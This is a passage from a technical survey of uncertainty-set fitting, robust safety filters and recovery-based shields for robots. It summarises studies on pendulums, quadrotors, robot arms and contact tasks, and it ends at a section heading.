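The stricter relations are often faster to fit. Reachset conformance allows a different explanation at every time step, so a ten-step recording of the pendulum adds 185 unknown errors to the program. Trace conformance requires one explanation for the whole recording and adds 32. With 100 recordings of 50 steps each, the reachset fit took 15 seconds and the trace fit took 1.4 seconds.

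### Compensating for linearisation error

With a solution of the linear program, the linearised model can reproduce the recordings, but the original nonlinear model might still be unable to. ConfID therefore adds an error term to the nonlinear model at each step. The range of this term includes the negative of every possible linearisation error, so the term can always cancel the error, and the nonlinear model can reproduce everything that the linearised one can.

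ConfID finds the range by bounding the second derivatives of the model's equations. The resulting error bound grows with the square of the distance from the predicted motion, so stronger disturbances require more compensation.

Lützow and colleagues tested this on the quadrotor by scaling its disturbances from a quarter to four times their standard size. With compensation, the nonlinear model reproduced every recording used in the fit and, under simulation conformance, about 96% of new ones. Without compensation, coverage under simulation conformance was about 90% for the weakest disturbances and 70% for the strongest. Compensation made the sets 7% larger per output dimension for the weakest disturbances and 30% larger for the strongest. The quadrotor has two outputs, so 30% per dimension means about 69% more area.

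A step-by-step game doesn't always need the extra term for linearisation error. The equations of the pendulum and the arm are linear in the torque, the knocks and the noise, so a single step from a known state has no such error. The quadrotor's thrust depends on the square of the rotor command, so the quadrotor needs the term even for one step.

Shields that predict several steps ahead may allow for the linearisation error twice. The fitted sets already include an allowance for it, but standard reachability software linearises the fitted model again and adds its own. Lützow and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method because it makes the predicted sets larger than necessary.

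### More factors need more recordings

The coverage guarantee comes from the same scenario bound as the measured simulator gap. Here, only the d scaling factors count as fitted quantities, so the number of errors β doesn't affect the bound. With N recordings, average coverage is at least 1 − d/(N + 1).

The table shows this lower limit for 200 recordings. The last column gives the number of recordings needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

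| Fit | Factors | Average coverage with 200 recordings | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simulation | 3 | 98.5% | 124 |
| Pendulum, reachset or trace | 5 | 97.5% | 181 |
| Arm, reachset or trace | 7 | 96.5% | 234 |
| Quadrotor, simulation | 10 | 95.0% | 311 |
| Arm, simulation | 13 | 93.5% | 386 |
| Quadrotor, reachset or trace | 16 | 92.0% | 458 |
| Arm, one factor per input | 24 | 88.1% | about 650 |

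Each extra factor requires roughly 25 to 30 more recordings. The arm's model has 24 uncertain inputs: six motor torques, a disturbance for each of 12 state variables, and noise on six angle sensors. Lützow and colleagues therefore made some inputs share a factor. For simulation conformance, they kept the 12 disturbances separate but used one factor for all six torques, whose proportions they took from two recordings they had set aside.

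Such a template needs less data but allows fewer explanations of the recordings. ConfID finds the smallest sets for the given model and template, but another template might give smaller ones. A template can also make the fit impossible. If the engineer leaves knocks out of the pendulum model, the current angle and velocity determine the next angle exactly. Under simulation conformance, the model then can't explain a recording that differs from that angle by even a millionth of a radian.

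The bound counts every factor, including those that turn out to be zero, so it is often pessimistic. In the pendulum tests, only two or three recordings typically determined the reachset and trace fits, although the bound allows for five. Across 2,400 fits, coverage fell below the limit for 99% confidence five times, although up to 24 failures would have been acceptable.

### Coverage and set sizes in the tests

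For the main comparison, Lützow and colleagues drew 50 data sets of 200 recordings for each of the three systems. They fitted a model to each data set and tested it on 100 new recordings.

The main baseline, the residual box, puts a box around the nominal model's prediction errors and rescales it using recordings held back for this purpose. The table shows the results for the quadrotor, with sizes given per output dimension relative to ConfID's reachset-conformant model.

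| Method | Relation | New recordings covered | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfID | trace | 97% | 1.01 |
| Residual box | trace | 91% | 1.30 |
| ConfID | simulation | 98% | 1.67 |
| Residual box | simulation | 97% | 1.75 |

ConfID's sets are clearly better than the box for predicting outputs. For the relation required for a step-by-step game, their advantage is only about 5% per dimension, less than the variation between data sets. Simulation conformance itself makes the sets 1.67 times as large per dimension, or 2.8 times the area.

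The reachset-conformant models take less computation to fit, but on the pendulum and the quadrotor they reproduced none of the new recordings as complete traces, even though their sets were almost the same size as those of the trace-conformant models. The models fitted for simulation conformance satisfied all three relations on nearly all new recordings.

ConfID's coverage was also more consistent than that of methods that hold back part of the data. In the quadrotor's reachset fits, ConfID covered at least 90% of new recordings in all 50 data sets. Coverage fell below 90% in up to 16 data sets with the residual box, and in up to 12 with a variant of ConfID that held back data for rescaling.

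Each recording in these tests lasts only half a second, which is ten steps for the pendulum and the quadrotor and five for the arm. The guarantee covers that whole half-second instead of a single step, but nothing beyond it, so a guarantee for longer runs requires longer recordings.

### Friction in the arm's joints

The arm's results are incomplete because of friction. Dry friction in a joint opposes the motion, so it reverses when the joint changes direction. The model approximates this jump with the smooth function tanh(20ω), where ω is the joint's velocity. Most of the change happens between −0.1 and 0.1 rad/s, so the curve bends very sharply there.

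ConfID bounds the linearisation error using the sharpest bend in the friction curve over the range of possible velocities. Near standstill, a velocity uncertainty of 0.1 rad/s gives a bound of about 1.5 times the joint's full dry friction. An uncertainty of 1 rad/s gives about 154 times, although the friction can change by at most twice its full value. The excessive bound widens the range of velocities at the next step, which increases the next bound, and after a few steps the predicted sets grow without limit.

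The bound diverged when Lützow and colleagues ran the models fitted for simulation conformance for several steps. They could still measure the linearised model's coverage, but they report no set size for these models. They left torque uncertainty out of the reachset and trace fits because it would have caused the same problem. Even so, the bound diverged in one of the 50 data sets.

A step-by-step game would avoid the divergence, but the arm's 12 state variables are far too many for a grid. A practical shield for such an arm would probably have to predict several steps ahead, so it would need a tighter bound on the friction error. Lützow and colleagues name tighter bounds as future work.

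### When the guarantee applies

The guarantee assumes that future motion comes from the same distribution as the recordings. For the arm, each recording is a window that starts at a random time in one of 34 trajectories, and the test windows come from the same 34 trajectories. Good coverage in this test is therefore weak evidence of good coverage on a new trajectory with different speeds or loads. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold when operating conditions change.

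It also applies to the measured signals, which may differ from the true motion. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the arm's angles, velocities and torques before the fit and kept ten values per second, so the sets may not cover fast vibrations that the smoothing removed.

The earlier car study shows how far outliers can lie from the rest of the data. Lützow and Althoff fitted the uncertainty sets to 84 recordings of six time steps each and tested them on 304 recordings of ten steps each. The predicted sets contained 98.9% of the test measurements. Enlarging all the uncertainty sets by 20% raised this only to 99.2%, and covering every measurement required sets three times as large.

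If the robot changes, the engineer has to update the sets. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fit them to new recordings and require the new set to contain a copy of the old one, scaled by a factor between 0, which discards the old uncertainty, and 1, which keeps all of it. On a test bench for car brakes, they doubled a gain in the pressure controller, and for about 0.2 seconds the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. Refitting with a factor of 0.99 and a single new recording raised the allowance for errors in braking torque to 2.7 times its old size. When there are no new recordings, they enlarge the set by engineering judgement, without any statistical guarantee.

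### Robots that touch things

ConfID needs smooth equations, but the forces on a robot change abruptly when it touches something. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) fitted models to two three-joint robots that pressed a rounded tip against a wooden board. Like the bouncing ball, each robot is a hybrid system. It has one set of equations for free motion and another for contact.

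Timing and position matter much more in contact. The fitted stiffness of the first robot's contact is about 36,500 N/m, so a 1 mm error in the board's height changes the predicted force by about 36 N. Tang and Althoff therefore use separate uncertainty sets for disturbances during motion, measurement errors, and errors in the state just after the robot touches or leaves the board.

They cut each recording at the moments when the nominal model makes or breaks contact, then fit the disturbance sets for each part with a linear program. An outer search adjusts physical parameters, such as the stiffness and the board's height, and repeats the fit. They chose reachset conformance because stricter conformance relations are harder to achieve with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise. Reachset conformance is enough to check whether a planned press might exceed a force limit, but not for a game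 in which the controller reacts to every measurement.

Tang and Althoff fitted the first robot's model to ten recordings, five with the tip hitting the board at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The predicted sets contained all measurements at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, speeds not used in the fitting. The sets didn't contain the measurements at 0.25 m/s, because a hit at that speed tilts the robot's mounting and the model has no term for tilting.

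Adding a single recording at 0.25 m/s was enough to cover the other runs at that speed and those at 0.225 m/s. But it also raised the allowance for error in the contact force from about 154 to 240 N in either direction, compared with an example safety limit of 300 N. The allowance doesn't depend on speed, so an engineer who used the wider model for every task would apply the larger allowance to gentle touches as well. It would be better to keep the narrower model for normal speeds.

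One recording of the second robot similarly extended the original model to both robots. At 0.1 m/s, the new model missed some of the second robot's positions by less than 0.2 mm, for 0.05 seconds. The allowance for error in measured height rose from 0.27 to 1.3 mm.

These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee coverage. The scenario bound is informative only when there are more recordings than fitted numbers, and the contact equations alone have 28 fitted numbers (14 scaling factors and 14 coordinates for the centres of the sets).

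## Safety filters built on fitted linear models

Besides a fitted disturbance set, a shield also needs a safe set and a fallback policy that keeps the robot inside it. Computing these on a grid is infeasible with a dozen state variables, but ordinary optimization software can find both if the model is linear. Gruber and Althoff (2023), in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, build a running filter from raw measurements for systems whose disturbance set is unknown.

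### Fitting the model and its error together

The data are triples of a state x, an input u and the state x′ one time step later. Gruber and Althoff look for matrices A and B, a centre c and half-widths g that solve a linear program:

minimise g₁ + … + gₙ, subject to |x′ − Ax − Bu − c| ≤ g for every triple

The solution is a model x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w lies in a box with centre c and half-widths g. This model can reproduce every triple in the data.

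Engineers more often fit A and B by least squares and then draw a set around the remaining errors. Least squares keeps the typical error small, but the size of the set depends on the largest error, which the linear program minimises directly. In a test with two state variables, the least-squares set fluctuated as data came in and was sometimes larger than the true disturbance set. The linear program's set grew steadily towards the true set without exceeding it.

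The fitted disturbance box approaches the true one from below, so it is too optimistic. If the real system is linear, its true matrices and true disturbance box satisfy every constraint in the program, so the optimal box can't be larger than the true one and is usually smaller. In an example with three state variables and true disturbances of up to 0.04 in each, a box fitted to 100 triples left out about 10% of the true one. The program fits 21 numbers in this example, so the scenario bound guarantees an average coverage of only 79%. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the program fits 60 numbers to 100 triples, and the bound drops to 41%.

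That quadrotor flies without wind, so its disturbance set consists entirely of motion that a linear model can't reproduce. For example, the thrust can vary by about 0.95 m/s² in either direction. At a tilt of 15 degrees, this changes the sideways acceleration by 0.25 m/s², which a linear model misses because it has no term for the combination of tilt and thrust.

### Invariant sets and the backup controller

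A set is robust positively invariant under a fixed controller if the system never leaves it once inside, whatever disturbances occur. The smallest such set shows how far disturbances alone can push the system. In a system with one state variable, x′ = ax + u + w, with |w| ≤ W and the controller u = −kx, each step multiplies the effects of earlier disturbances by a − k. These effects add up to at most W/(1 − |a − k|). With a = 1.2 and k = 0.6, the smallest invariant set reaches from −2.5W to 2.5W, and keeping the system there takes inputs of up to 1.5W.

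Gruber and Althoff use this idea to build a safe set in two steps:

1. They choose a feedback matrix K and compute where the system can be after some number of steps under u = Kx, starting from any permitted state. This gives a small set around the smallest invariant one. They then check that a system starting in the small set returns to it without breaking any limit on the way.
2. They surround this with a larger zonotope. For each of its generators, the program finds a sequence of extra inputs that would bring the corresponding displacement to exactly zero if there were no disturbances. It makes the generators as long as possible while keeping all reachable states and inputs within their limits.

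When the backup controller takes over, it writes the current state as a combination of generators and adds the same combination of stored input sequences to Kx. This works because a linear system's response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each input. At the end of the sequence, only the accumulated disturbances are left, and these lie in the small set, where Kx alone keeps the system safe forever.

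### The smallest change to the input

An input is safe if it keeps the system in the safe set for every w in the box. At every step, the filter looks for the safe input closest to the desired one. Solving this problem takes time, so the filter works one step ahead, checking the next input while the system carries out the current one. If it finds no safe input, or the solver runs out of time, the backup controller takes over.

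Working ahead increases the uncertainty in the predicted state, because the filter has to allow for two disturbances instead of one, and the system's own motion may amplify the first. In the example of an unstable system with three state variables, this uncertainty grows from 0.04 to between 0.13 and 0.15, while the permitted states only range from −1 to 1.

Gruber and Althoff tested the filter on four simulated systems, on a laptop and with a time step of 0.1 seconds.

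| System | State variables | Training triples | Time for first safe set | Average time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a damped spring, no disturbance | 2 | 600 | – | no updates needed |
| Unstable linear system | 3 | 100 | – | 57 ms |
| Nonlinear quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 100 | 19 s | 145 ms |
| Linearised quadrotor with wind | 12 | 1,000 | 40 min | 1.01 s |

An existing method that approximates the largest safe set more tightly took over a minute with three state variables and hadn't finished after 24 hours with six.

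For the mass on a spring, the filter changed the desired input only in the first two of 201 steps. In the first step, the desired input of 0 would have raised the velocity to 1.01, above its limit of 1, so the filter applied −0.2 instead (inputs could range from −2.5 to 2.5). An earlier filter intervened much more often on the same task. Gruber and Althoff don't report how much the filter changed inputs in the other three systems, so those tests are evidence of how fast the filter runs, but not of how little it intervenes.

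### Measurements that contradict the set

If a new measurement falls outside the box, the filter moves the nearest side of the box out to include it and leaves A and B unchanged. It then checks that a small safe set still exists and recomputes the large one. During this update, the old backup controller runs without a valid guarantee. The method also does not protect the system from the disturbance that triggers the update.

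The 57 ms update fits into a single time step, but the update for the largest system takes about ten steps. Even to reach these times for the two quadrotors, the program has to use a shortcut that only rescales the original zonotopes.

The unstable system needed 38 updates in 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, and most of them came early. About 41 would be expected by chance, given six sides and 100 training triples, because after n measurements the next one has a probability of roughly 1/(n + 1) of setting a new record on any given side of the box. Updates therefore become rarer but never stop, and another 900,000 steps should bring about 14 more.

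Some designers multiply the fitted set by a safety factor instead. Gruber and Althoff object that nobody knows how to choose the factor without making the filter too conservative. In their unstable example, a factor of 1.3 would have covered everything, but only because the simulated disturbances stop sharply at 0.04. The recordings of the automated car, which had a few extreme outliers, needed a factor of three.

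### A feedback gain that changes the disturbance set

Gruber and Althoff choose the feedback matrix separately from the disturbance set. Liu and colleagues, in their 2021 study of reachset conformance, choose the two together for a real Schunk arm with six joints. Their software cancels the known forces on the arm, so that each joint should simply accelerate as commanded. The command is

u = q̈_d + ω²(q_d − q) + 2ζω(q̇_d − q̇)

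Here q is the joint's angle, q_d is the planned angle, and dots denote velocity and acceleration. A higher natural frequency ω corrects errors more forcefully, and ζ sets the damping. The optimization chooses ω, ζ and the sizes of the uncertainty sets together to minimise the size of the tracking error's smallest invariant set, while keeping the model consistent with the recordings and the motors within their limits.

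One reason to choose the model and the controller together is that a high gain suppresses disturbances but amplifies sensor noise. When either could explain a deviation, the gain determines which explanation gives the smaller tracking error. A new gain also changes how the arm moves, which can reveal behaviour missing from the old recordings. Liu and colleagues therefore run the arm with the new controller, add the new recordings if they contradict the model, and repeat the optimization.

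They tried six models with different amounts of detail. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a natural frequency of 100 rad/s, five times the hand-tuned value. The models without delay generally produced gains that were too high, and the real arm became unstable. Recordings of the unstable motion then required such large disturbance sets that the next optimization had no solution.

A short calculation shows that an ideal joint with ω = 100 rad/s and the chosen damping becomes unstable if the delay exceeds about 7 ms. Liu and colleagues assume that communication with the arm takes 4 ms in each direction, or 8 ms in total. Their most detailed model includes this delay and the program that estimates joint velocities. This model led to a frequency of about 19 rad/s, at which the ideal joint tolerates a delay of about 34 ms.

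The table shows the results for the most detailed model, which needed only one round for all six joints. The error bound adds the largest angle error in radians to the largest velocity error in rad/s, so it doesn't show how far a joint can be from its planned angle.

| Joint | Acceleration available for corrections (rad/s²) | Fitted disturbance (rad/s²) | ω (rad/s) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
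| 1 | 17 | 1.37 | 19.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 1.74 | 4.9 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.18 | 18.7 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.14 | 20.9 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.09 | 19.3 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 17 | 3.79 | 21.8 | 0.67 |

The second joint has a fairly small disturbance but by far the largest error, because its motor has little acceleration to spare. Its acceleration limit is 7.27 rad/s², and Liu and colleagues reserve 3 rad/s² for the planned motion. Optimizing the velocity estimator as well reduced the joint's error bound to 0.85.

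The hardware evidence for these bounds is limited. A round counts as successful if the recordings from a validation run are consistent with the model, but this doesn't show how the arm behaves on other trajectories or with a heavy load.

### The largest disturbance a filter can withstand

A designer can also start from the limits on states and inputs and ask how large the disturbance set may become before no filter can work. For a system with one state variable, a few lines of algebra give the answer:

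x′ = ax + u + w, with |u| ≤ U, |w| ≤ W and |x| ≤ X

Suppose that a is greater than 1, so that the state grows unless the controller acts. An interval from −r to r is a robust safe set if it meets two conditions:

- **W ≤ r.** The disturbance comes after the controller has chosen u, so even a perfect controller can miss its target by W.
- **ar − U + W ≤ r.** At the edge of the interval, the strongest possible input has to outweigh both the growth of the state and the worst disturbance.

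The second condition limits r to at most (U − W)/(a − 1). An r that meets both conditions exists only if W is no larger than this limit, which simplifies to aW ≤ U. Since r can't exceed X either, the largest tolerable W is the smaller of U/a and X. The factor a appears because a disturbance grows for one step before the controller can respond.

With a = 1.2, U = 1 and X = 3, the ceiling on W is 0.83. The safe set reaches from −2.5 to 2.5 when W is 0.5, from −1 to 1 when W is 0.8, and from −0.83 to 0.83 at the ceiling. Just above the ceiling there is no safe set, so a designer who watches only the set's size may get little warning before it disappears.

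Design choices can lower the largest W that a controller can withstand. The controller u = −0.6x needs inputs of up to 1.5W, so it can withstand a W of only 0.67, while u = −1.2x can withstand the maximum of 0.83. If a controller has to choose every input one step early, each disturbance grows for two steps before the controller can respond, and the maximum falls to U/a², or 0.69.

For a robot that stays where it is when it receives no commands, a is 1 and the ceiling is U or X. The published margins for the small wheeled robots were mostly above U, so they left no safe set.

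With more state variables, the disturbance set has a shape as well as a size. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets* (2023) describes several ways to find the largest disturbance set. One method starts from a known invariant set and enlarges the disturbance set until the known set would stop being invariant. Another fixes the shape of the disturbance set and finds the largest scaling factor that still allows an invariant set within the limits. The paper's own method computes the disturbance set and the invariant set together from the limits alone. *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (2021) contrasts this task with identification, where the goal is a small disturbance set that explains the data.

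Ellipsoids make the calculation manageable for larger systems. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2025, revised 2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, design a filter that limits how far a small quadrotor can rotate away from level flight. They express the conditions on the ellipsoid, the backup controller and the motor limits as matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. For a given disturbance bound, their program finds the largest ellipsoid by volume. The square of the disturbance bound enters these inequalities linearly, so nearly the same program could maximise the bound instead. Pordal and colleagues credit Usoro and colleagues with computing ellipsoids for maximum disturbance tolerance as early as 1982. The system may tolerate larger disturbances than this method shows, because a safe set of another shape may exist where no ellipsoid works.

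### Model, motors or limits

If the fitted set is larger than the ceiling, the designer has to reduce the model error, strengthen the actuators or relax the specification. The formula for one state variable shows which change would help. The table starts from the example above, with a fitted W of 1.

| Design | Largest tolerable W | Fitted W | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (U = 1, X = 3) | 0.83 | 1.0 | none |
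| Wider limits (X = 4) | 0.83 | 1.0 | none |
| Better model | 0.83 | 0.7 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Stronger motor (U = 1.5) | 1.25 | 1.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Stronger motor, tight limits (U = 1.5, X = 0.9) | 0.90 | 1.0 | none |

Wider limits on the state don't help the original design, because its motor is too weak. In the last row, the motor is strong enough but the limits are too narrow. Where a safe set exists, reducing W by 0.1 or raising U by 0.1 widens the set by 0.5 on each side, until it reaches the limits.

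Better modelling can greatly reduce the fitted disturbance without new hardware. When Liu and colleagues added the delay and the velocity estimator to their model, the fitted disturbance for the first joint fell from 2.20 to 0.76 rad/s² on the same recordings. (The 1.37 in the table comes from the later fit, which also optimized the gain.) For the second joint, a gentler planned motion would also help, because it would leave more acceleration available for corrections.

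The model of Pordal and colleagues' quadrotor clearly needed the improvement. The external torque on the drone is at most a tenth of what the motors can produce about each axis. But a linear model of its attitude has an error that grows with rotation speed, and a simple design covers this error with one constant bound, set for the fastest permitted rotation. The assumed worst-case disturbance can then turn the drone even when it isn't rotating. At limits of 60 degrees and 5 rad/s, the drone would have to rotate at up to 2.6 rad/s to hold its attitude against this fictitious drift.

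Pordal and colleagues compared the constant bound with one proportional to rotation speed for 120 combinations of limits on angle and speed. The inequalities had a solution for only 35 combinations with the constant bound and for all 120 with the proportional bound, although the drone, its motors and the actual model error were the same.

In simulations of a 28-gram quadrotor with a 60-degree limit, the filter kept the rotation below about 48 degrees, even during manoeuvres that flipped the drone over without the filter. However, the controller uses extra torque to cancel gyroscopic effects, and the design doesn't count this torque towards the motor limit. At the highest permitted rotation speed, this torque could reach 1.6 times that limit.

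The ceiling can also serve as a check while the robot is running. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) estimates the disturbance online and bounds the estimation error. For systems with a single input, the filter computes a signed reserve that shows whether any permitted input still satisfies the safety condition.

A fitted set just below the ceiling leaves too little margin, because a set fitted to limited data usually grows when more data arrive. In Gruber and Althoff's unstable example, it could grow by almost 30% on one side. If an update makes the set too large for the chosen feedback matrix, the filter has no valid safe set until someone finds a better matrix or changes the design.

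## Checking recovery manoeuvres with enlarged reachable sets

The filters for linear models compute a large safe set before the robot starts, which took 40 minutes for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. A recovery-based shield avoids most of this work because it needs only a small region where the fallback policy keeps the robot safe, such as the states close to a standstill. Outside that region, the shield checks before every action whether the fallback policy could still bring the robot back.

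### The check before each action

At every time step, the shield does the following:

1. Take the action that the task policy proposes and predict the next state.
2. From that state, predict the path under the fallback policy for N steps. N is the horizon.
3. Surround each predicted state with a set that is large enough to contain the real state, given all the errors that can occur up to that step.
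4. Check that every set misses all obstacles and that the last set lies inside the known safe region.
5. If the check succeeds, carry out the proposed action. If not, carry out the fallback policy's action.

The robot starts inside the safe region. It takes a proposed action only after the shield has checked that the fallback policy works from the next state. If the next check fails, the robot can follow the fallback policy until a later check succeeds. This argument holds only if the enlarged reachable sets contain the robot's real path and the fallback policy keeps the robot in the safe region under every admissible disturbance.

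Checking one path takes far less computation than finding all safe states, but the shield considers only one manoeuvre. A shield whose fallback policy only brakes rejects an action if braking afterwards would lead to a collision, even if swerving would not.

### How errors grow along the path

Let e(k) be the largest possible distance between the real state and the predicted state after k steps. The standard bound is

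e(k+1) = L e(k) + w, with e(0) = 0

Here w is the largest error that a single step can add, which engineers can estimate from measurements like those on the Robotarium. L limits how much one step can stretch an existing gap, so two copies of the robot that start a distance r apart and receive the same action are at most Lr apart one step later. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026) proves this briefly by adding the stretched old gap to the new error. The solution is e(k) = w(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), or kw if L is exactly 1. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds w/(1 − L).

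The table shows the result for an error of 1 cm per step.

| L | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 30 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 13 cm | 66 cm | 26 m |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 12 m | 4,100 km |

Even values of L slightly above 1 limit the horizon. In a drone example from *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), L is 1.05 and the horizon is 30 steps. By the end of the horizon, the allowance for error takes up about 31% of one permitted range and 37% of another, compared with about 14% and 17% if L were 1 and the error per step were the same. If the horizon were extended to about 47 steps, the allowance would fill the narrower range. In a three-variable example from *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (2025), any horizon longer than ten steps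 leaves no permitted states.

Some of this growth occurs because the formula overestimates the error. For an object with a position and a velocity and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the smallest valid L is about 1.05, because an error in velocity also causes an error in position. If each step can add 0.01 m/s of velocity error, the formula gives a combined error (in metres and metres per second) of 0.68 after 30 steps and 28.7 after 100. The true worst cases are 0.53 and 5.1, respectively. A separate bound for each state variable, like the growth bounds for grids, avoids this overestimate.

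Feedback can reduce L only if it responds to the gap between the real path and the predicted one. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) explains that when both paths receive the same input, the robot's own L applies, even if the controller calculated that input from the measured state. In the one-variable system from the linear filters (a = 1.2), a fallback policy that replays a stored sequence of inputs has L = 1.2, and the error can reach about 1,180w after 30 steps. If the policy also corrects the gap with the same feedback as before (k = 0.6), L drops to 0.6 and the error never exceeds 2.5w. The planned inputs then have to leave room for the corrections.

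For a nonlinear robot, adding feedback doesn't guarantee that L falls below 1, so the designer has to prove it separately. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) uses such an analysis for a racing car. The width σ of the tube around the planned path changes at the rate

−(β − L_E)σ + f

where β is the rate at which feedback closes gaps, L_E limits how quickly the disturbance changes with the state, and f is the assumed uncertainty. For a constant f, the tube settles at a width of f/(β − L_E) if feedback closes gaps faster than the disturbance widens them.

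### Sampled boxes around the fallback path

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extended recovery-based shields to nonlinear robots with random disturbances. The method assumes that the nominal model and the disturbance distribution are known. Its fallback policy plans a path to a standstill and replans at every step to stay close to that path. A linear feedback controller takes over near the end of the path.

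To test whether a state is recoverable, the program simulates many fallback runs from it with random disturbances. At each time step, it draws a box around the deviations from the planned path. The state passes if the planned path, widened by these boxes, stays safe and the final box lies inside the safe region.

The number of simulated runs N determines the guarantee. For a robot with n state variables, a box contains at least a share 1 − ε of new runs with confidence 1 − δ if

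N ≥ (n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ))/ε²

where e is 2.718. A path of T steps has T + 1 boxes, so the probability that a run leaves at least one of them is at most (T + 1)ε.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 runs and robots with four state variables. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an ε of about 15% per box, so with seven boxes the bound on the failure probability exceeds 100%. Reducing ε to 1% would take about 590,000 runs. (The formula counts a box in n dimensions as having complexity n. Using the correct value, 2n, raises the 15% to 20%.) The scenario bound from the Robotarium measurements is much tighter. A four-dimensional box has eight sides, so eight numbers have to be fitted, and with 1,500 samples this bound gives an ε of about 0.9% at the same confidence.

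But more samples would not make the robot safe forever. The main theorem guarantees only that if the current state is recoverable, the next one very probably is too. Li and Bastani call this a key shortcoming and explain that a stronger guarantee is impossible under their assumptions, because at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the robot out of the safe set. If that chance were 0.1%, the robot would have only a 37% chance of staying in the safe set for 1,000 steps. The disturbances in their experiments were bounded, so a permanent guarantee might have been possible there.

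Two shortcuts in the program invalidate the proof. To run fast enough, it uses the same boxes everywhere, calculated once from a fixed starting state. It also uses a safe region estimated from simulated runs, without a proof that the robot stays in it.

The shield's simulated tests used a cart balancing a pole and two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, with disturbances that changed velocities by up to 0.01 per step. The robust shield had no failures in 150 runs per task, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. The task policy alone was often unsafe, and a shield without boxes was only slightly safer. The robust shield reduced performance only slightly in most tasks, but in the hardest one, where the particle steers like a car, it lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

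Li and Bastani attribute the good results to their controller overestimating the reachable sets, which makes it safer than the theorem suggests. It probably also helps that leaving a box causes a collision only if an obstacle is right next to it, and that the fallback policy replans after every disturbance.

### Ellipsoids from a learned model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) drop the assumption that the robot's model is known. They learn the model during training as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger where there is little data, so the shield is more cautious in unfamiliar states. The designer still has to supply a linear fallback policy and a region where that policy is safe.

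The shield starts with a small Gaussian distribution around the measured state. At each step along the fallback path, it calculates the mean and covariance of the next state and treats the result as Gaussian again. It then constructs an ellipsoid with a radius of 3.82 standard deviations by default and checks it against the obstacles and the safe region. This method needs no sampling, whereas a sampling method would need about 46,000 runs per check for a tolerance of 0.01% and 99% confidence.

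With that tolerance at each step, the theorem gives a safety probability of at least 98% for an episode of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000. Goodall and Belardinelli can extend this to unlimited time by reducing the tolerance at every step so that the total stays below a fixed limit. With their formula and a limit of 10%, the tolerance at the millionth step is about 10⁻¹⁴, which requires an ellipsoid of 7.7 standard deviations. The ellipsoids grow slowly, but no realistic amount of data could show that the distribution is Gaussian that far from its mean.

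The theorem assumes that the learned model is well calibrated and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. In one obstacle task, the distributions failed a test of the Gaussian assumption at 13 of 21 time steps, mostly the later ones. The measured deviations were small, but the guarantee depends on rare outcomes, where small deviations matter most. The proof also applies the tolerance for a single ellipsoid to the whole recovery path. Over 20 steps, the risks could add up to about 20 times the stated tolerance.

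The tests covered ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. With the shield, there were some violations before the model was well calibrated, but every episode was safe at the end of training. The table compares the shield with PPO-Lag, a learning method that penalises violations but doesn't block them.

| Task | Reward with shield | Reward with PPO-Lag | Safe episodes with PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
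| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Pass one obstacle (harder version) | 22.9 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Pass two obstacles | 15.5 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Drive under a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.9 | 0% |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

The perfect score for hopping is misleading, because the robot never learned to hop. It has 11 state variables, and the safe region around its standing position was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The fallback policy kept the robot standing still for the whole episode, which earned the full reward for not falling. Even this small region isn't proven safe, since Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate region with only 256 simulated runs.

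A weak fallback policy also reduces performance in simpler tasks. In the first obstacle task, the fallback policy reduces the velocity by about 15% per step, so the robot needs 0.55 units of distance to stop from top speed, compared with 0.20 under full braking. The shield must therefore keep the robot almost three times as far from the obstacle as full braking would require, before any allowance for error.

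A shorter horizon makes this shield more restrictive, because the fallback policy has less time to reach the safe region. Once the horizon is long enough for a typical recovery, extending it further has no significant effect. In the obstacle tasks, 20 or 40 steps are enough for the robot to stop from top speed. But the computing time keeps growing with the horizon. For the pole, one check took 0.7 seconds with 5 steps, 1.7 seconds with 20 and 6.5 seconds with 100, which is too slow for balancing a real pole.

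### Finding the closest safe action

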